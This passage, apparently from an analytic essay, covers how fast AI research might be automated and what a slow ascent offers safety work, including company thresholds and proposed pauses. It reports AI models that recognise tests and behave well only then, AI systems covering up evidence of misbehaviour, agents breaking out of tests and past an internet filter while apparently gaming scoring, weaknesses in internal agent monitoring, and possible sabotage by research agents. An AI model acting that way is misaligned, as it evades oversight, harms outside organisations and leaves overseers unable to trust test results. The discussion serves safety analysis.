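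This objection applies more to the 2025 scenario than to the November update, because most of the new methods don't use task lengths. Task length also understates how useful AI can be under supervision. If an assistant fails at half of its two-hour tasks but a researcher can spot the failures in five minutes, the assistant may still save a lot of time. But a company that wants to replace its researchers needs AI to work reliably without them, so Naam's data are better evidence about the date of full automation than about the present research speed-up.

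#### Whether good ideas are a separate obstacle

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked them what stood in the way. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

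Most of them described a gradual ascent. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with programming to working more independently and eventually to making scientific discoveries. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. One researcher at a leading company objected to the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement does not exist today but will suddenly start working one day.

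They disagreed about the later stages. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was in recognising a good idea rather than producing one. A doctoral student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine learning tends to reproduce what is typical.

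One company researcher did believe in a threshold, which he called a "bootstrapping level". A model passes it when it can do things such as judge and rank its own answers, so human time no longer limits progress. These abilities are much narrower than human-level research ability. His threshold is closer to Burtsev's view that a better way of checking experiments could push the feedback past its critical level without making AI more intelligent overall.

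The length of the ascent therefore depends partly on whether judgement improves along with coding or needs a separate breakthrough. The straight-line method in the November update assumes that the trend in research taste will continue. The doctoral student would not expect that trend to reach the rare, valuable ideas. Tests from 2026 support the update's assumption for small experiments with quick scores, but they barely cover the choice of research problems.

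We can't tell from the interviews which group is right. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. One author also developed the categories alone. Each group had reasons to lean one way. Company researchers had seen fast progress at first hand but worked where investors reward ambitious claims, while academics described a culture in which people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, so some participants may have changed their minds.

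### How long the takeoff would last

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors from both sides of this divide, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In September 2026, before METR's report, they were less definite about the first duration than the AI Futures Project was later. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations extend METR's trend on test tasks, so Naam's objection applies directly to them. They also wrote that people should take seriously the possibility of even full automation within the next few years.

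For the second duration, they use historical estimates of the return to research to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. On average, these estimates are high enough for the loop to sustain itself. Software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

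This result is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on computing power and data to keep the calculation simple. For two of the three fields behind their average, the range of plausible returns also includes values too low for the loop to sustain itself. The ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, but a full frontier training run now takes three months or more. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far this can go. With severe limits on chips or training time, takeoff could last many years even after a short ascent.

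If those limits don't hold progress back, a gradual ascent would shorten takeoff too. The calculation starts from today's pace of software progress. Suppose instead that AI has already doubled this pace by the time a company automates the last of its research. The first doubling then takes 2.25 months, and the pace has to rise only fivefold to reach ten times today's. The same formula gives about eight months for that, rather than 17.

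## What a slow ascent gives to safety work

If AI takes years to reach human-level research ability, people can use those years for safety work. This means research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the security, monitoring and rules that limit the damage when the systems don't.

The hope is that a slow ascent gives researchers both extra time and weaker systems to experiment on, which would resemble the dangerous ones far more closely than anything they had before. Those systems will sometimes fail, and because they are weak, people should survive the failures and learn what to fix. The systems can also do part of the safety research.

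Safety work benefits from both time and help from AI, but these benefits partly compete. On the strict threshold view, AI that can't speed up AI research presumably can't do much for safety research either, so safety researchers have the whole period before the threshold but little help from AI. On the gradual view, AI can help them earlier, but it also speeds up AI research, which leaves them less time.

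### Work that has to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work on an existential risk is worth most. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People working long before a problem arrives can't see its details, so much of their work is aimed at the wrong target. Someone who designed safeguards in 2014 for one kind of AI would probably have picked a kind that nobody went on to build.

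Ord's other considerations favour an early start. A field's direction is easier to change before much work has gone into the wrong one. Better skills and methods help in every later year, and so does recruiting people who then recruit others. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so ten times as many people can't finish it in a tenth of the time. He therefore recommended that people devote the next decade mostly to direction, skills and growth, and leave more of the direct research on specific risks for later decades.

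This plan assumed there would be later decades. The ten years of preparation ended in 2024, and the forecasts of November 2026 for a superhuman AI researcher left about a year for the direct research.

Scott Alexander argued against waiting in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015). He thought people could already study some problems without knowing how the eventual AI would work, such as a system seizing control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task that earns the reward. One reason he gave for starting at once was that takeoff might be too fast to begin the work after it starts. Another was Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad aims behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. He also argued that hard research takes a long time, so even a slow takeoff might not leave enough.

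A slow ascent weakens the first of these reasons, because people can see AI getting more capable. It doesn't help with the treacherous turn, since an AI waiting for its chance looks the same whether it waits a week or five years. How much it helps with an ordinary shortage of time depends on how much safety research people can do during the ascent.

The two essays conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Work to protect a model from theft by a well-funded government has to start early because it takes years of building and hiring, while nobody can test whether a particular model lies to its users until that model exists.

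### Calendar years and research-years

The earlier example, in which automating AI research takes ten years without AI's help, shows how the two kinds of time differ. On the threshold view, safety researchers get ten years of work done in those ten years.

Now suppose instead that capability research speeds up evenly from 1 to *s* as AI progresses, and that safety research gets a fraction *k* of the gain. If *k* is a third, safety research runs at twice its normal speed when capability research runs at four times. The amount of safety research done before full automation is then

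10 × (*k* + (1 − *k*) × ln(*s*) / (*s* − 1))

research-years, where a research-year is what today's safety researchers would do in a year without AI.

| Final speed-up of capability research | Calendar years | Safety research-years if AI doesn't help safety | If safety gets a third of the gain | If safety gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (threshold view) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 10 |
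| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 10 |

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, as much safety work gets done as on the threshold view, even though the time available shrinks to about a quarter. If AI helps safety research less, less safety work gets done, and the shortfall grows as AI gets more useful. More safety work gets done only if *k* is above 1, which would mean that AI speeds up safety research more than capability research.

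The research-years are also concentrated at the end. In the case with 5.0 research-years, about 2.1 fall in the last eight months. By Ord's point about nearsightedness, these are the most valuable, because researchers would then be working on systems very like the final ones. But work that has great serial depth or depends on people's schedules fits badly into eight months. The column without AI's help applies to a trial that requires observing a deployed system for a year, or a law that has to pass through a parliament.

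Anthropic is a rough present-day comparison. Suppose its models improve at twice the old pace, as METR estimates, while AI makes its safety research 1.3 times as fast (an invented figure). Capability progress that used to take a year then takes six months, and in that time the company does what used to be 0.65 years of safety research. It could close the gap by giving safety about 54% more people and chips. Outsiders can't tell whether it is doing this, because it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety work.

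### What weaker systems can teach

A method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Suppose researchers catch a model hiding its mistakes because it leaves obvious traces, and they train it until the traces disappear. They may have taught it to be honest or to hide its mistakes better. The difference hardly matters in a weak model, but they learn little from the experiment about a strong model, where the difference matters.

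When models improve gradually, researchers can develop a safety method on one model and check whether it still works on the next. If it has kept working through five such steps, they have some reason to expect it to work after the sixth. Being able to check this is probably the main benefit of a gradual ascent, and it doesn't require the ascent to be slow, because a quick one can pass through just as many models.

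The time available to study each model shrinks. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so a six-month study of the first would have ended after two successors were in use. The time shrinks further as the loop gets stronger. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

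Models that recognise tests are another problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it knows that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, a thousand tests will reveal about five failures, instead of the fifty they would reveal if it recognised none. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99% of tests, they will reveal one failure or none, and the new model will look about ten times as safe. Early models are easier to study partly because they are bad at recognising tests, so test results become less reliable as models improve and the results matter more.

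Researchers can catch a model that behaves well only in tests by watching what it does in ordinary use. That requires records that the model can't alter. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing those systems as critical to security.

People quickly found weaknesses in those tools once they looked. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. This fits the hopeful case, since a few weeks of work exposed holes that a much more capable agent might otherwise have found first. But it also shows that two leading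 companies were relying on monitoring that one or two outsiders could get past.

Other faults go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is hiding them. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and apparently nobody was harmed. But if AI progress runs at twice its old pace, a fault that goes unnoticed for eleven months lasts through almost two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

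### Handing safety research to AI

Whether *k* can get close to 1 depends on what safety research consists of. Much of it is engineering. Researchers build monitors, write tests, generate thousands of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and read the transcripts. AI already does this kind of work well, and there is no obvious reason it would speed up a safety team's coding less than anyone else's.

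Some of the harder questions can also be turned into tasks whose results a computer can check. Developers will one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, and researchers can imitate this now by training a strong model on answers graded by a weaker one. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how much of its potential the strong model reaches despite the flawed grades. AI agents can try hundreds of training methods and use this measurement to score each one.

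The real problem, though, has no answer key. An agent that raises the score might have found a better way to supervise, or just a quirk of the questions. In capability research, a false improvement usually shows up eventually, because the product disappoints customers. A false improvement in safety might show up only when a much stronger system does something terrible. So safety research needs more of the kind of judgement in which AI is still weakest. In the TASTE comparisons, which were between safety proposals, a leading model did not do much better than guessing.

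People can make up for this by checking the AI's conclusions, which is often easier than reaching them. But checking takes human time, which limits the speed-up. The available tests don't determine *k*, but they give more reason to put it below 1 than above.

Safety work can also speed up capability work. A reliable way to check AI-written experiments would make AI safer to use in research, but in Burtsev's model it would also strengthen the feedback.

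Finally, the AI doing the safety research may be unsafe. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. An agent with bad aims of its own could do the same. The usual answer is to rely on systems too weak to get away with sabotage, but these systems are also the least helpful for the research.

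### Whether the break-ins served as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

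These look like the failures the hopeful case predicts. They were serious and public, nobody died, and the companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

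The fixes soon failed. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI's response was much broader this time, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-6.2.

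The incidents served as warnings about particular weaknesses, but they slowed the ascent very little. At twice the old pace, a two-week pause loses about as much progress as used to take a month. Anthropic kept finishing new models, and in October METR still judged that Anthropic was moving at about twice the old pace.

Detection is another worry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and some of Anthropic's breaches stayed undisclosed for about three months. Seven hundred agents attacking a well-known company are hard to miss, but a system that hid its activity would give much less warning.

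### Thresholds in company policy

AI companies have set their own warning levels for AI research. Anthropic's is based on the speed of progress. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, an essay on the company's August risk report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". By the time progress reaches that speed, Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

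In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the level above Astra's "High" rating is "Critical". It requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, compared with 2024, in developing each new generation of models.

AI can reach both Anthropic's level and OpenAI's "High" before it has human-level research ability, so both companies already assume something like the gradual view in their policies. How much warning they get before full automation depends on the level they choose. In the example where the speed-up rises evenly from 1 to 10, research reaches double speed 21 months before full automation, but five times its normal speed only nine months before.

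Measuring the speed of the ascent takes up some of the warning time that a slow ascent gives. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it kept the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the 15 July cutoff.

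METR also concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying in a remark quoted by thezvi that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The dispute is partly about whether to count the whole increase in pace or only the part due to AI.

METR had disagreed with the company before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. To its credit, Anthropic keeps inviting such reviews and lets METR publish unwelcome conclusions. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the company for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

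Crossing a threshold matters only if it leads to action. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the company's current policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before reaching the third, then released a third-level model in 2025 without the detailed warning signs it had promised.

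Competition explains much of this. A company that stops alone gives up its lead and may not delay the dangerous system by much, because a rival will build it. That is a good reason for a company to want rules that bind everyone, and for others to doubt that voluntary thresholds will turn a slow ascent into time for safety work.

### Slowing down on purpose

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two". His essay proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

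A one-year pause in capability work adds more safety research the later it comes. In the example where safety research gets a third of the gain and the ascent contains 5.0 safety research-years, a pause at the start adds one research-year, a pause halfway adds 2.5, and a pause just before full automation adds four. A late pause also gives researchers better systems to study. But nobody knows exactly when full automation will arrive, so anyone who waits for the best moment to pause may miss it.

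Trump objected that the United States should not slow down, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The summer's pauses partly support him, since companies stopped voluntarily, but they stopped for weeks and Amodei was asking for years.

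A pause may also delay progress by less than its own length, because chips keep accumulating. In Greenblatt's model, if three years of research remain at today's pace, researchers' output stays constant and research chips double every year, the work takes about 2.1 years without a pause. With a one-year pause during which chips keep arriving, it takes about 2.7 years including the pause, a delay of less than seven months. To get the full year, an agreement would have to cover chips as well as research.

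Outsiders would also have to be able to check it. Besides the missing figures on automation, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements trace back to ideas from AI. Without such figures, outsiders could not tell whether a company had slowed down or only stopped making announcements. The RAND paper proposes policies meant to perform well across a range of trajectories, which is sensible when forecasts move by years within a few months. thezvi similarly wants any plan to be workable if the crucial events come in 2027 and to remain workable if they come later.

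Christiano's proposal in November went further than Amodei's. As thezvi reports it, he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The length of the pause would then depend on results, whereas a fixed one-year pause would end even if nobody had solved the problem. But there is no agreed test of when alignment is good enough, and companies waiting to resume would press for an easy one.

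### Problems that cannot be left to later AI

A popular reply is that people only need to align the first very capable AI, which can then solve the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this works for some problems but not others.

Leaving problems until an aligned superintelligence can help solve them fails when the problems arrive first. AI that speeds up research could make new weapons possible, or help a small group seize power, before such a system exists. Waiting also fails when a solution is available only beforehand. Countries and companies may agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up ahead, but once one of them is far in front, it has little reason to sign.

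Faster research also doesn't make people decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. It would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

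Institutions were already struggling to keep up when AI progress was much slower. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, appeared in January 2025. By October its leaders had to publish an update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could no longer keep up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work to begin now on measures that take a long time to arrange. They suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, removing rules that would stop governments from using advanced AI, and starting to develop laws for digital beings and for resources in space. Some of this work may be badly aimed because of what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance what will be needed. But much of it involves steps that must be done one after another,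 which Ord thought was a reason to start early, and it depends on negotiations that AI can't hold on people's behalf.
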